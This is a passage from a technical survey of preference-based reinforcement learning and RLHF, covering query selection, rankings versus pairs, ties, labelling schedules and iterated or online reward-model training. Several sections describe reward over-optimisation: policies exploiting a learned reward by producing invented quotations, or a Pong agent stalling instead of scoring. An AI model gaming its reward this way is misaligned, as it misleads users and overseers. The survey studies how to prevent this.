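One remedy is to let labellers report a tie. Lee and colleagues programmed a simulated labeller to do so whenever two clips had similar total rewards. With 2,000 queries on Quadruped, choosing pairs by disagreement or entropy produced more ties than the other rules but still led to higher returns. A tie is informative because it trains the reward model to give both clips the same total. On the same robot, a labeller who called ties was more useful than one who always chose the clip with the higher total, however small the difference.

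People may guess instead of calling a tie, and the guess enters the data as a real preference. The agents that Lee and colleagues tested often did badly when some labels were wrong. Selecting close pairs is therefore riskier with people than with a program that recognises ties perfectly.

Another remedy is to choose questions that people can answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık et al., 2019) proposes selecting queries by mutual information for this reason. In simulations and a user study with simple reward functions, this rule produced easier questions and faster learning. It favours a pair only if the answer is uncertain given the data so far, but each plausible reward function predicts a fairly definite answer. A labeller whose preferences match any of those reward functions would therefore find the question easy.

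*CLARIFY* (Mu and colleagues, 2025) learns which clips people can tell apart. It trains a network to represent each clip as a point, placing two clips far apart if labellers clearly preferred one, and then favours distant pairs when choosing new queries. Distance alone doesn't make a question useful, however. If one clip shows a robot walking and the other shows it lying on its back, anyone can answer, but the reward model probably predicts that answer already.

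Zhao and Jun's advice to ask about pairs whose ranking is uncertain conflicts with the advice to ask easy questions, but only when the uncertainty comes from a small reward gap. If the gap is large but the reward model has seen too little data to predict which trajectory is better, both kinds of rule would select the pair.

### Pairs that matter to the policy

A query can be easy to answer and make the reward model more accurate, yet fail to improve the policy. Hu and colleagues called this query–policy misalignment in a 2023 paper of that name. A policy learns from the rewards for behaviour it produces now or might produce after a small change. If a robot can already walk, labels on different ways of falling over make the reward model more accurate overall but do little to improve the robot's gait.

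Old recordings make the problem worse. Suppose an agent has stored the same amount of behaviour from each of 100 rounds of training. Only a tenth of the clips come from the last ten rounds, so if the program pairs clips at random, only 1% of pairs will have both clips from those rounds. To avoid this, Hu and colleagues take query clips only from the most recent trajectories. They also train the policy more heavily on recent behaviour, where the reward model has fresh labels.

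Recent clips are not always necessary. Adikari and colleagues drew their queries from behaviour the agent had collected while exploring, before it learned the task. On the running robot, the agent still achieved more than 90% of the return of one trained on the true rewards. Running may be a favourable case, because even clumsy movement shows how speed relates to reward.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example of a wasted query in *OPRIDE*. Two actions end the task immediately, with rewards that could be anything from −1 to 1. Two others earn nothing at first but lead to states from which the agent can earn a lot. A rule that selects queries by reward uncertainty compares the two actions that end the task, although a good policy would choose neither.

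Their method, OPRIDE, therefore measures disagreement about value, which includes the rewards still to come. It works on a fixed set of recordings. Before each query it trains two reward models, and for each of them a value function, which estimates the total future reward from any state. It then looks for the pair of clips on which the two value functions differ most about the gap between the clips:

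score = |(V₁(A) − V₁(B)) − (V₂(A) − V₂(B))|

Suppose the first value function gives clips A and B values of 5 and 2, and the second gives them 1 and 4. A is ahead by 3 under the first and behind by 3 under the second, so the score is 6. If the second gave them 15 and 12, the score would be zero, because A would be ahead by 3 under both.

Yang and colleagues compared this rule with disagreement about reward and with random choice on seven simulated manipulation tasks, using ten simulated labels per task and the same policy training throughout. Average scores were about 83 for OPRIDE, 57 for disagreement and 58 for random choice. Most of OPRIDE's lead over random choice came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping an object. On the other five, the lead ranged from 0.5 to 22.5 points.

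Policies trained on fixed recordings can also score well with a meaningless reward, because the training keeps them close to the recorded behaviour. When Yang and colleagues set every reward to zero, the policy scored 57.5 on a pushing task, compared with 59.1 for OPRIDE, so the ten labels contributed little there. A sweeping task gives much better evidence for OPRIDE's rule for choosing queries, because the policy scored 78.5 with ten queries chosen by OPRIDE, 28.7 with ten random queries and 29.0 with zero rewards.

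OPRIDE needed far fewer labels than other methods on some tasks. On a hammering task, the others needed several times as many queries to match it. Its score there rose from 50 with ten queries to 76 with 20, but only to 80 with 100. Training the reward models and the policy took about an hour on one graphics card. But OPRIDE has to update its value functions before every query, for 10,000 steps before the first and 100,000 before the tenth, or 550,000 over the first ten queries. The labeller therefore has to wait between questions, or the developer has to ask several at once and accept that the later ones will be less well chosen.

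Yang and colleagues also tried OPRIDE on five Atari games with 15 human labellers, who each made 50 comparisons per game. It outscored four other methods on every game. On Breakout it scored 257, compared with 126 for a method that uses disagreement about reward. These methods also differ in how they train the policy, so this test can't show how much of the improvement came from the choice of queries.

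### Generating pairs to ask about

OPRIDE can only choose among behaviours that someone has already recorded. An agent that is still learning can produce new ones, but only if it can find a way to reach the states involved. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) points out that searching directly for the most informative trajectories is computationally intractable even in small environments, and proposes an alternative that relies on randomness.

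1. Fit a reward function to the labels collected so far, and work out the range of reward functions that would also fit.
2. Draw one reward function at random from a somewhat wider range.
3. Train a policy to maximise it.
4. Ask a labeller to compare a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy.

While the labels leave a lot uncertain, the random draws differ and the agent tries varied behaviour. As labels accumulate, the draws become more alike and the comparisons concentrate on behaviour that is probably good. This method can need few queries, but every round includes a full run of reinforcement learning. A second version collects trajectories in batches and chooses which pairs to label with an optimal design rule. It performed about as well with far fewer queries, and several people can label a batch at once.

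A language model can produce new responses to any prompt, so choosing pairs means deciding how to sample them. Drawing both responses from the current policy keeps the labels relevant, but as training makes the policy more consistent, its responses grow more alike and the labeller has fewer differences to judge.

The sampler in *PILAF* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) keeps queries close to the current policy while pulling the two responses apart. For some of the pairs, it draws one response from a version of the policy that has moved further from the reference policy, and the other from a version that has moved back towards it. With π for the current policy and π_ref for the reference policy, the two versions are

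π₊ ∝ π × (π / π_ref)^β and π₋ ∝ π × (π_ref / π)^β

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Take a prompt with two possible responses, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 20% and 80% and the current policy 40% and 60%. If β is 1, π₊ gives them 64% and 36%, and π₋ gives them 20% and 80%, the same as the reference policy. The comparison therefore tests whether the change that training has made so far was an improvement and whether to continue in that direction. With a smaller β, both versions stay closer to the current policy.

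Feng and colleagues derived this sampler from the goal of RLHF. When the policy defines the reward, as in DPO, updating the policy to fit the labels on these pairs moves it in roughly the direction that most increases the true reward minus the KL penalty. Equally accurate labels on other pairs can move it in a less useful direction. The extra compute goes into generating the text, because the sampler has to run the reference policy alongside the current one.

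## Should labellers judge separate pairs or rank several trajectories?

Besides choosing informative pairs, a program can learn more from a fixed number of answers by using the same clip in several comparisons. If a labeller prefers A to B and B to C, the program can infer that the labeller also prefers A to C, so two answers give three comparisons. This assumes that preferences are transitive. Two answers about four different clips don't allow a third comparison to be inferred, because the pairs have no clip in common.

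Ranking K clips gives a preference for each of the K(K − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ranking eight clips gives 28 comparisons. A labeller can produce that ranking in at most 17 judgements using merge sort, a standard sorting method. They sort the clips in pairs (4 judgements), merge the pairs into fours (at most 6) and merge the fours (at most 7). But the ranking covers only eight different clips, whereas 17 separate pairs could cover 34.

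An implied comparison can be as reliable as a direct answer. Suppose A, B and C have total rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller prefers A to B 73% of the time, and B to C equally often. Both answers are right 53% of the time and both are wrong 7% of the time. The answers imply an order for A and C only in these cases, and that order is right in 88% of them. A labeller asked directly would also prefer A to C 88% of the time.

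However, the implied comparison adds no new evidence, because a reward model that scores A above B and B above C already scores A above C. Adding the third comparison only changes how much each clip counts in training. Any gain must come from that weighting or from a better choice of clips to compare.

### Ranking responses to one prompt

OpenAI collected whole rankings to train InstructGPT, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes.

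1. Generate between four and nine responses to a prompt.
2. Ask a labeller to rank them.
3. Split the ranking into all the pairs it implies.
4. Score each response once with the reward model, average the loss over all the pairs from that prompt, and use them together in one training batch.

Ranking four to nine responses for each of about 33,000 prompts gives between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. When OpenAI shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Each of nine responses appears in eight pairs, so one pass could train the model on the same response eight times. Keeping each prompt's pairs together stopped the overfitting and improved predictions of held-out labels. It also reduced computation, since nine responses need only nine scores, while scoring the 36 pairs separately would take 72. Lambert adds that averaging the loss over each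 prompt's pairs stops prompts with more responses from dominating. Without averaging, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four.

OpenAI ranked responses to speed up labelling but did not publish a measure of the gain per judgement. Reading takes much of the time when responses are long. Annotators for *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day. Each comparison took about 12 minutes, including any fact-checking, or four minutes for each of the three pairs it implies.

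Annotators can also give more detail about text they have already read. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses, and only 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, which produced an average of 10.4 training pairs per judgement instead of one. But the extra pairs are valid only if the rewrites are improvements.

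### Comparing each new clip with an earlier one

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposed SeqRank, in which labellers compare only two clips at a time. SeqRank has a chain version, in which they compare each new clip with the previous one, and a root version.

1. Ask the labeller to compare two clips and keep the winner as the best so far.
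2. Draw a new clip and compare it with the best so far.
3. If the new clip wins, record that it beats every earlier clip. If it loses, record only that comparison.
4. Repeat from step 2, then train the reward model on both the direct and the implied comparisons.

If the clips come in random order and never tie, the nth clip has a 1 in n chance of being the best so far. It then beats all n − 1 earlier clips. Otherwise the answer gives one comparison, so the average is

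(1/n) × (n − 1) + (1 − 1/n) × 1 = 2 − 2/n

The root version therefore approaches two comparisons per answer, while the chain version averages about 1.39. Each question after the first also needs only one new clip, so 100 answers require 101 clips instead of 200.

With the same number of simulated answers, the root version raised the average reward on five movement tasks by 29.0% over separate pairs. Most of this gain came from a four-legged robot whose reward doubled, and the other four tasks together gained 13%. On six manipulation tasks, the average success rate rose from 66% to 82%. The chain version gained 10.3% in reward on the movement tasks but only 1.2% in success rate on the manipulation tasks.

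Hwang and colleagues also ran a study with 35 people. Five of them trained a simulated running robot from scratch with 200 answers, and the root version earned 47.7% more reward than separate pairs. Participants rated their satisfaction with the root version at 3.93 out of 5, compared with 2.20 for separate pairs, and said that comparing clips with their current favourite was convenient. The reward result comes from only five people, but the satisfaction scores suggest that reusing a clip can make labelling easier.

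### Sorting clips into a ranked list

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduces LiRE, which builds full rankings of clips from a fixed set of recordings.

1. Start a list with one random clip.
2. Draw another clip and ask the labeller to compare it with the middle of the list.
3. Continue in the better or worse half, depending on the answer, until the clip has a place. If the labeller calls a tie, put the two clips in the same group.
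4. After 100 answers, start a new list.
5. Train the reward model on every pair within each list, including ties.

A list built from 100 answers holds about 47 clips. LiRE obtained an average of 11.3 comparisons per answer, while SeqRank obtained 2.2 on the same tasks. With 500 simulated answers, policies trained with LiRE succeeded 75% of the time across eight manipulation tasks, compared with 40% for ordinary reward learning from separate pairs.

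Ranking explains only part of this difference. LiRE also replaces the exponentials in the Bradley–Terry formula with the totals themselves, which it keeps positive:

P = R(A) / (R(A) + R(B))

Choi and colleagues tested the two changes separately. The table shows average success rates over three of the tasks, which were closing a box, turning a dial and pulling a lever.

| | Usual formula | LiRE's formula |
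| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate pairs | 37% | 53% |
| Ranked lists | 49% | 75% |

Ranking added 12 percentage points with the usual formula and 22 with LiRE's. Choi and colleagues also report that LiRE with 200 answers did better than ordinary reward learning with 1,000 separate pairs, though its formula may also account for some of that difference.

Longer lists generally worked better. With 500 answers divided into lists of different lengths, the success rate on a button-pressing task was 37% with separate pairs, 67% with five lists and 78% with a single list. In a test with 200 human answers per method, LiRE succeeded 91% of the time, SeqRank 74% and separate pairs 43%, and all three used LiRE's formula. But one of the researchers gave all the answers, and the test covered only one task.

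LiRE's main practical drawback is that each question depends on the previous answer. A hundred people can label separate pairs at the same time, but a single list has to grow one answer at a time. Using several lists lets people do some of the work in parallel.

### Is a longer ranking worth the effort?

The usual model for rankings is the Plackett–Luce model, which *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) applies to RLHF. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. For three items,

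P(A, then B, then C) = [exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C)))] × [exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C)))]

With totals of 2, 1 and 0, this probability is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. With only two items, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) extends DPO to rankings in a similar way, so a developer can use rankings without a separate reward model.

Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) proved in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* that longer rankings can reduce the number of queries needed. For a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, their upper limit on the reward a policy loses shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT), where T is the number of rankings and K is the length of each. Going from pairs to rankings of eight halves this limit, as would collecting four times as many pairs. They also proved that no method can guarantee a loss that shrinks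 faster than 1/(K√T), which would make a ranking of eight worth at most 16 pairs.

These figures, which ignore constant factors, equate one ranking with 4 to 16 pairs, but sorting eight items can take 17 judgements. The theory therefore shows that one ranking can replace several pairs, but not that ranking takes fewer judgements. Ranking reduces labour only if people can order eight responses much faster than they could judge the pairs one by one. Asking for just the best response is quicker, but *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) proved that picking only the winner from a larger set gives no faster rate of learning than comparing pairs.

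In simulations, Lee, Yi and Oh found that longer rankings led to better choices when the number of rankings stayed the same. Splitting each ranking into pairs worked better than fitting the Plackett–Luce model directly and took less computation.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026), a more recent robot experiment, found no consistent advantage for rankings. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged pictures of a robot arm at work. In each round of training it answered four queries, either comparing two pictures or ranking three to five. Four rankings of four pictures imply 24 pairwise comparisons, six times as many as four pairs.

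| Queries | Opening a drawer | Closing a door | Pressing a button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of four, Plackett–Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of four, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of five, Plackett–Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of five, split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |

The success rates varied widely over only five runs per method, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. It still gives little reason to expect six times as many comparisons to be as useful as six times as many answers.

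### Mistakes and circular preferences

When labellers rank clips, one wrong answer can affect many implied comparisons, whereas with separate pairs it affects only one. Suppose a new clip is better than all 15 clips in a list, and the labeller first compares it with the middle clip. If the labeller gets this comparison wrong and the rest right, the new clip ends up just below the middle clip, and eight of its 15 comparisons are wrong.

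Mistakes between similar clips do much less damage. If the new clip belongs just above the middle, the same mistake puts it just below, and only one comparison is wrong. Choi and colleagues tested a harsher case by reversing up to 30% of simulated preferences regardless of how close the clips were. LiRE's success rate fell less than that of separate pairs, and on one task it did better with 30% of answers wrong than separate pairs did with none wrong.

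Preferences can also be circular. A person might prefer clip A of a robot to clip B because the robot is faster, B to C because it is steadier, and C to A because it is quieter. A sorting program infers from the first two answers that A beats C, so the labeller never compares them. Judging separate pairs could reveal the circle, but a reward model that gives each clip a single score couldn't represent it.

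Hwang and colleagues argue that ranking many clips at once may also strain people's memory, although they did not measure this. SeqRank and LiRE avoid the problem by showing two clips at a time. In *EditScore* (2025), experts ranked five edited images and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. This reduced inconsistency before the rankings were converted into pairs for testing reward models, but each ranking needed more than one expert.

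### Ties and graded answers

Ties made simulated labels more useful on Quadruped, but people differ in when they call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged the same 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of disagreements between two annotators, one had called a tie and the other had preferred one of the answers. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators called ties at rates from 0% to 25.7%, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus.

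Ties can also cause errors in ranked lists. Suppose a labeller calls a tie whenever two rewards differ by less than 0.5, and three clips have rewards of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8. The first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first by 0.8. LiRE could put all three in one group and so record a false tie between the first and third. When Choi and colleagues made their simulated labeller call more ties, LiRE lost much of its advantage.

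A labeller may also be unable to choose between two clips because each is better in a different way, such as one robot being faster and the other safer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate label for such incomparable pairs. Treating them as ties would wrongly teach the reward model that the clips are equally good.

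A developer can use graded answers to set the target in the cross-entropy loss instead of reducing them to plain choices. If "much better" means a 95% chance of preferring the winner and "slightly better" means 70%, the reward model should learn reward gaps of about 2.9 and 0.8. The developer has to choose these percentages, and labellers may not use the words consistently. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, describes a slider that allows finer answers but considers it impractical for choices among more than two options.

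*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested how stable graded answers are by asking ten people to repeat 75 judgements after three days. They chose the same side in 73.9% of the pairs they had first marked "much better" and in 58.6% of those marked "slightly better", though the gap could be due to chance in a sample this small. The researchers still used only the 291 "much better" pairs out of 821 judgements for their reward model. This gave them clearer labels but discarded nearly two thirds of the answers, including all the ties. Giving the weaker preferences a softer target would have kept some of that information without more labelling.

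## How often should the labeller be asked, and at what stage of training?

A developer with a budget of 1,000 labels could collect them all before training, spread them evenly through the run, or collect most of them near the start or the end. Early labels guide the policy from the start, but they describe clumsy behaviour that soon disappears. If most labels come late, they describe behaviour close to that of the finished policy, but the policy may already have spent most of its training on a poor reward.

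### Do labels have to keep arriving?

A reward model learns from people's labels of the policy's behaviour, but that behaviour then changes during training. Suppose a language model invents a quotation in one response out of 10,000, and the reward model scores invented quotations highly. A set of 1,000 labelled pairs contains 2,000 responses, so it has an 82% chance of including no invented quotations. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, so invented quotations become more common. If they appear in a fifth of all responses, the next 1,000 pairs will include about 400 examples, and labellers can mark them down.

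When a policy is trained on a fixed reward model, the learned score almost always improves, but by people's own standards the policy improves only for a while and then often gets worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this usual pattern, which is called over-optimisation. Larger reward models and more labels reduce it but don't remove it.

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all the labels are collected at the start of training. They used simulated labels, 700 for each robot task and 5,000 for each Atari game, and the agents did badly. The Pong agent, for example, learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept a rally going indefinitely.

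The likely reason is that an untrained Pong player misses most balls and hardly ever scores. Comparing clips of its play can teach the reward model that missing is bad, but the clips contain almost nothing about scoring. Once the agent can return every ball, the reward model gives it no extra reward for a winning shot. A shortage of labels can't explain the failure, because an agent trained with 3,300 simulated labels spread over training did nearly as well on the same game as one trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback while the agent is learning.

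Asking throughout training helps most if the questions are about the policy's recent behaviour. Hu and colleagues' *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares drawing every query from recent behaviour with drawing 20% or 50% of them from the agent's whole history, and attributes continual improvement to the recent clips.

### Spreading a fixed budget

In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues asked most often at the beginning. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels (175 out of 700) compared clips of an untrained policy. On Atari, the first 500 of 5,500 labels did. The Atari reward model trained on those 500 for 200 passes before the agent started learning, because an untrained reward model might have taught the agent bad habits that it could never lose. From then on, the rate of labelling fell in proportion to

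c / (T + c)

where T is the number of frames so far and c is 2 million for the robots and 5 million for Atari. The rate is half its initial value after c frames and a tenth of it after 9c.

At this rate, the number of labels that have arrived by frame t is proportional to ln(1 + t/c). In a run of 10c frames, the total is proportional to ln 11, or 2.40. Half of the labels have arrived when 1 + t/c reaches √11, or 3.32, which happens at t = 2.32c, 23% of the way through the run. The second half of the run receives about a quarter of the labels, and the last tenth receives 4%.

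The Atari reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so new labels carried enough weight. In a run of length 10c, it would reach that limit 23% of the way through and drop the last of the 500 labels on untrained play at about 32%. By the end, it would have stopped using 2,500 of its 5,500 labels, although they had already helped shape the policy.

Human labellers followed the schedule only approximately, because contractors worked at uneven rates. Progress on the Hopper task was irregular because one contractor departed from the usual schedule. Christiano and colleagues suggest that uneven labelling may partly explain why human labels often did slightly worse than simulated ones on Atari, since a burst of answers can cover only a narrow part of the game.

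Their experiments did not compare the falling rate with a steady one. Lee and colleagues made that comparison in the B-Pref benchmark and also tested a rising rate. All three schedules used the same total number of queries, answered by an error-free simulated labeller. The falling schedule doubled the size of the first batch of queries, and the rising one halved it. Over ten runs per schedule, neither brought a large gain in most tasks, and Lee and colleagues judged both less effective than the steady rate.

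*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) reports much the same result for a method that learns from ratings of single clips. The method collects ratings more often early in training and takes a set share of its clips from the agent's better attempts. Removing both features made little difference in two of three simulated tasks, and keeping either one was enough to maintain performance. Using both brought a small but consistent improvement. Methods that learn from comparisons did worse with the same front-loaded schedule than with a steady one.

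A steady rate is therefore a reasonable default. But all of these schedules included queries throughout training, so their results don't contradict the Pong result. The B-Pref test also changed the size of the first batch only by a factor of two, and a more extreme schedule could do more harm.

### Making the first queries count

An untrained robot moves at random, and two clips of it twitching on the floor give a labeller almost nothing to compare. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, let the agent explore before anyone answered a question. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

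exploration reward = ln(distance to the k-th nearest state in its records)

Before people compare any clips, the agent explores, earning a reward equal to the natural log of the distance between its state and a nearby state it has already visited. Before rescaling, a state at a distance of 2 earns 0.69 and one at a distance of 0.1 earns −2.30. The agent therefore learns to move in varied ways, so the first clips show differences that people can judge. Exploration takes computing time but no labels.

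PEBBLE's other technique, relabelling, recalculates the reward of every stored step of the agent's past behaviour each time the reward model changes. PEBBLE trains the policy with an off-policy algorithm, which needs less practice because it can learn from the stored behaviour of earlier policies. Each step is stored with the reward that the reward model gave it at the time. Suppose the reward model gave 0.8 to a step in which the robot slid along on its back, and new labels have since reduced this to 0.1. Without relabelling, the stored reward would still be 0.8 and the policy would go on learning to slide. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh behaviour, which takes much more practice.

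With 1,400 simulated labels, PEBBLE performed as well as training on the true reward in three movement tasks. With the same number of labels, a reimplementation of the 2017 method did worse than it did when trained on the true reward. On the four-legged robot, relabelling alone improved performance greatly, and exploration improved it further. Exploration also helped the 2017 method on two of the three tasks, so it can help without the rest of PEBBLE.

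The researchers also trained agents using their own answers to the queries. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 queries, compared with the 900 Christiano and colleagues had used. Nobody scored the two backflips on a common scale, so the ratio of 18 to 1 is only a rough guide to the saving in queries.

PEBBLE may also explain why the schedule mattered so little in B-Pref. Lee and colleagues tested the schedules on PEBBLE agents, which had already explored before the first query and could apply late labels to old experience. An agent that starts with random movement and discards old experience might depend more on when the labels arrive.

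*SENIOR* (2025) continues the exploration after labellers start answering. It steers the agent towards unfamiliar states that resemble those labellers have preferred, so the agent doesn't waste practice on new but useless states. Its results were promising on six simulated manipulation tasks and four with a real robot. Language models rarely need this preparation because they can already write varied responses before RLHF begins.

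### Collecting labels in rounds

Developers of language models often collect labels in rounds, using the policy from each round to generate the responses that people compare in the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that RLHF in production is rarely a single pass, because developers keep updating the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces the approach to a 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who had found their reward models unreliable for high-scoring responses, which were scarce in the training data. A better policy produces more such responses, so each round adds data in the score range needed to train the next policy.

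Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds with small open models to test whether repeated rounds stop over-optimisation or only delay it. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. A reward model with seven billion parameters served as the labeller and also judged the results. In each round it labelled responses to 1,000 prompts. The KL penalty was weak enough for the policy to move far from its starting point.

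In the first round, the policy's true score, given by the simulated labeller, rose and then collapsed, falling below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that had moved just as far still had positive scores. The gap between the learned reward and the true one narrowed with each round, though more slowly after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

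Having more labels in total may explain part of this improvement, but not all of it. One version of the experiment discarded all earlier labels and trained each reward model on only the newest 1,000. The collapse at high divergence still disappeared with the fourth reward model, even though the policy restarted from the same model each time. Labels on a trained policy's responses were therefore more useful than the same number of labels on the starting model's responses.

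### What to keep from earlier rounds

A developer starting a new round already has old labels, an old reward model and a partly trained policy. Wolf and colleagues varied what they did with each.

Keeping all the labels worked best. The advantage was clearest at KL divergences of 50 to 200, where reward models trained on all the labels led to higher true scores than those trained on only the newest. A mixed sample of old and new labels, held to a constant size, did only slightly better than the newest labels alone. The benefit of keeping all the labels therefore seems to come mainly from having more of them, and much less from their variety.

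Merging new labels with those from earlier rounds makes the reward model more expensive to train. If each of four rounds adds 1,000 labels, a developer who merges them will train on 1,000, then 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 labels, or 10,000 in all, compared with 4,000 for one who uses only the newest. Labels from people usually cost far more than this extra computing.

The result seems to conflict with the 2017 practice of keeping only the last 3,000 Atari labels. One difference is that an Atari agent never returns to random play, so labels on that early play lose their relevance. A language model that restarts from its original version each round goes through its early behaviour again, where the old labels still apply.

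Wolf and colleagues fitted a new reward model from the same base network in every round. They also tried combining it with the reward models from earlier rounds by averaging their scores or weights. With 70 million parameters, neither method did much better than using the newest reward model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores came close to the results of merging the labels by the fourth round, as did a more cautious method that used the lowest score from any of the reward models. Combining scores requires running every old reward model throughout policy training, so merging the labels is simpler if the developer still has them.

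Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round kept their faults. On average, they over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with true scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Long training had also made their responses less varied, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to try.

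A compromise is to move the starting point only part of the way towards the latest policy:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × latest policy

The formula averages the weights of the two networks, with η between 0 and 1. If η is 0, the policy always restarts from the original model, and if η is 1, it continues from the last round. Values in between led to steady improvement from round to round but still did worse than full restarts, and they could not recover the runs that had over-optimised most. They worked better with the larger reward model, which was harder to exploit.

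Restarting repeats a lot of computation. Each round took 6,000 training steps, so four rounds took 24,000, but only the last 6,000 trained the final policy directly. The earlier policies contributed by producing responses to label. Restarting also limits how far the policy can improve, since each round has to relearn what the previous policy had learned. These experiments used very small models and a simulated labeller, so the advantage of restarting may not hold for a large reward model trained on far more labels.

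### Updating after every batch

Shorter rounds keep the labels closer to the current policy, but retraining from scratch each round soon takes a lot of compute. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of using up to 200,000 labels with a nine-billion-parameter language model.

- Offline collection takes all the responses from the starting model, then fits the reward model and trains the policy once.
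- Periodic collection stops after every 25,600 labels. It then fits a new reward model to all the labels so far, retrains the policy from the starting model and uses the result to generate the next responses.
- Online collection makes small adjustments to the existing reward model and policy after every 64 labels.

With periodic collection, 200,000 labels take about eight rounds. If each round trains a new reward model with one pass over all the labels so far, training processes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 rounds' worth of labels, compared with eight for offline collection. Halving the length of each round would raise this from 4.5 to 8.5 times the offline work. Online collection avoids this growth because it keeps updating the same reward model instead of retraining from scratch.

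But a policy that never restarts can't shed its mistakes that way, and Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods improved for a number of batches and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and returning to an earlier version of the policy avoided it, but both led to weaker results. Their remedy was to add a small positive constant, ε, to the signal that tells the policy how strongly to reinforce a response:

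signal = P(this response beats the other) − ½ + ε

If the reward model gives one response a 73% chance of winning, then without ε the signals for the two responses are 0.23 and −0.23, which cancel out. With an ε of 0.01, they are 0.24 and −0.22, so training slightly favours responses that the policy already gives, as well as favouring the better of the two. In the experiments, adding ε prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate.

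With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched offline training on 200,000. It also chose which responses to compare by how much the label would reduce uncertainty about the reward, so the tenfold saving isn't due to frequent updates alone. A large reward model trained on human preferences both supplied the labels and judged the final policies. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline RLHF but clearly worse than their online method, consistent with the earlier evidence for separate reward models.

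### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

A program can also decide, one case at a time, whether to ask. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) presents theoretical algorithms that request a label only when plausible reward functions differ enough in how they rate a pair of trajectories. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) applies a similar idea to robots that adapt while they work. Its method estimates how much an answer would improve the robot's behaviour, and asks a person to choose between two actions when the expected benefit justifies the question. The method outperformed others while asking fewer questions in simulations, user studies and tests on a real robot.

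For language models, *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses an ensemble of reward models to answer the easier questions. Each round of the method has five steps.

1. Generate 20 responses to every prompt in a batch with the current policy.
2. Have each reward model vote for its favourite response to each prompt.
3. Measure how divided the votes are, using the entropy −Σ s ln s, where s is the share of votes that a response received.
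4. Divide the prompts into a high-disagreement group and a low-disagreement group.
5. Ask the labeller about the first group, and let the reward models label the second.

With four reward models, a unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, a 3–1 split 0.56, a 2–1–1 split 1.04 and a four-way split 1.39. The dividing line goes where it maximises

(share below) × (share above) × (difference between the two group averages)²

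Suppose six prompts have entropies of 0, 0, 0, 0.56, 1.04 and 1.39. Dividing them after the third prompt gives a between-group variance of 0.248, and dividing them after the fourth gives 0.256. The method uses the division with the largest variance, so the labeller sees only the last two prompts.

AERO uses the reward models' own labels to train the policy but never the reward models, which would otherwise be trained on their own mistakes. It also drops pairs for which every reward model predicts a nearly even preference, since these are probably hard for anyone to judge.

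Singhal and colleagues tested AERO on two language models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, using a reward model as the labeller. With the same number of labels, AERO's policies beat the original model more often than online DPO's policies did. They also did better than policies from SEA, which chooses informative responses but asks about every prompt, though the margin was narrower on the smaller model.

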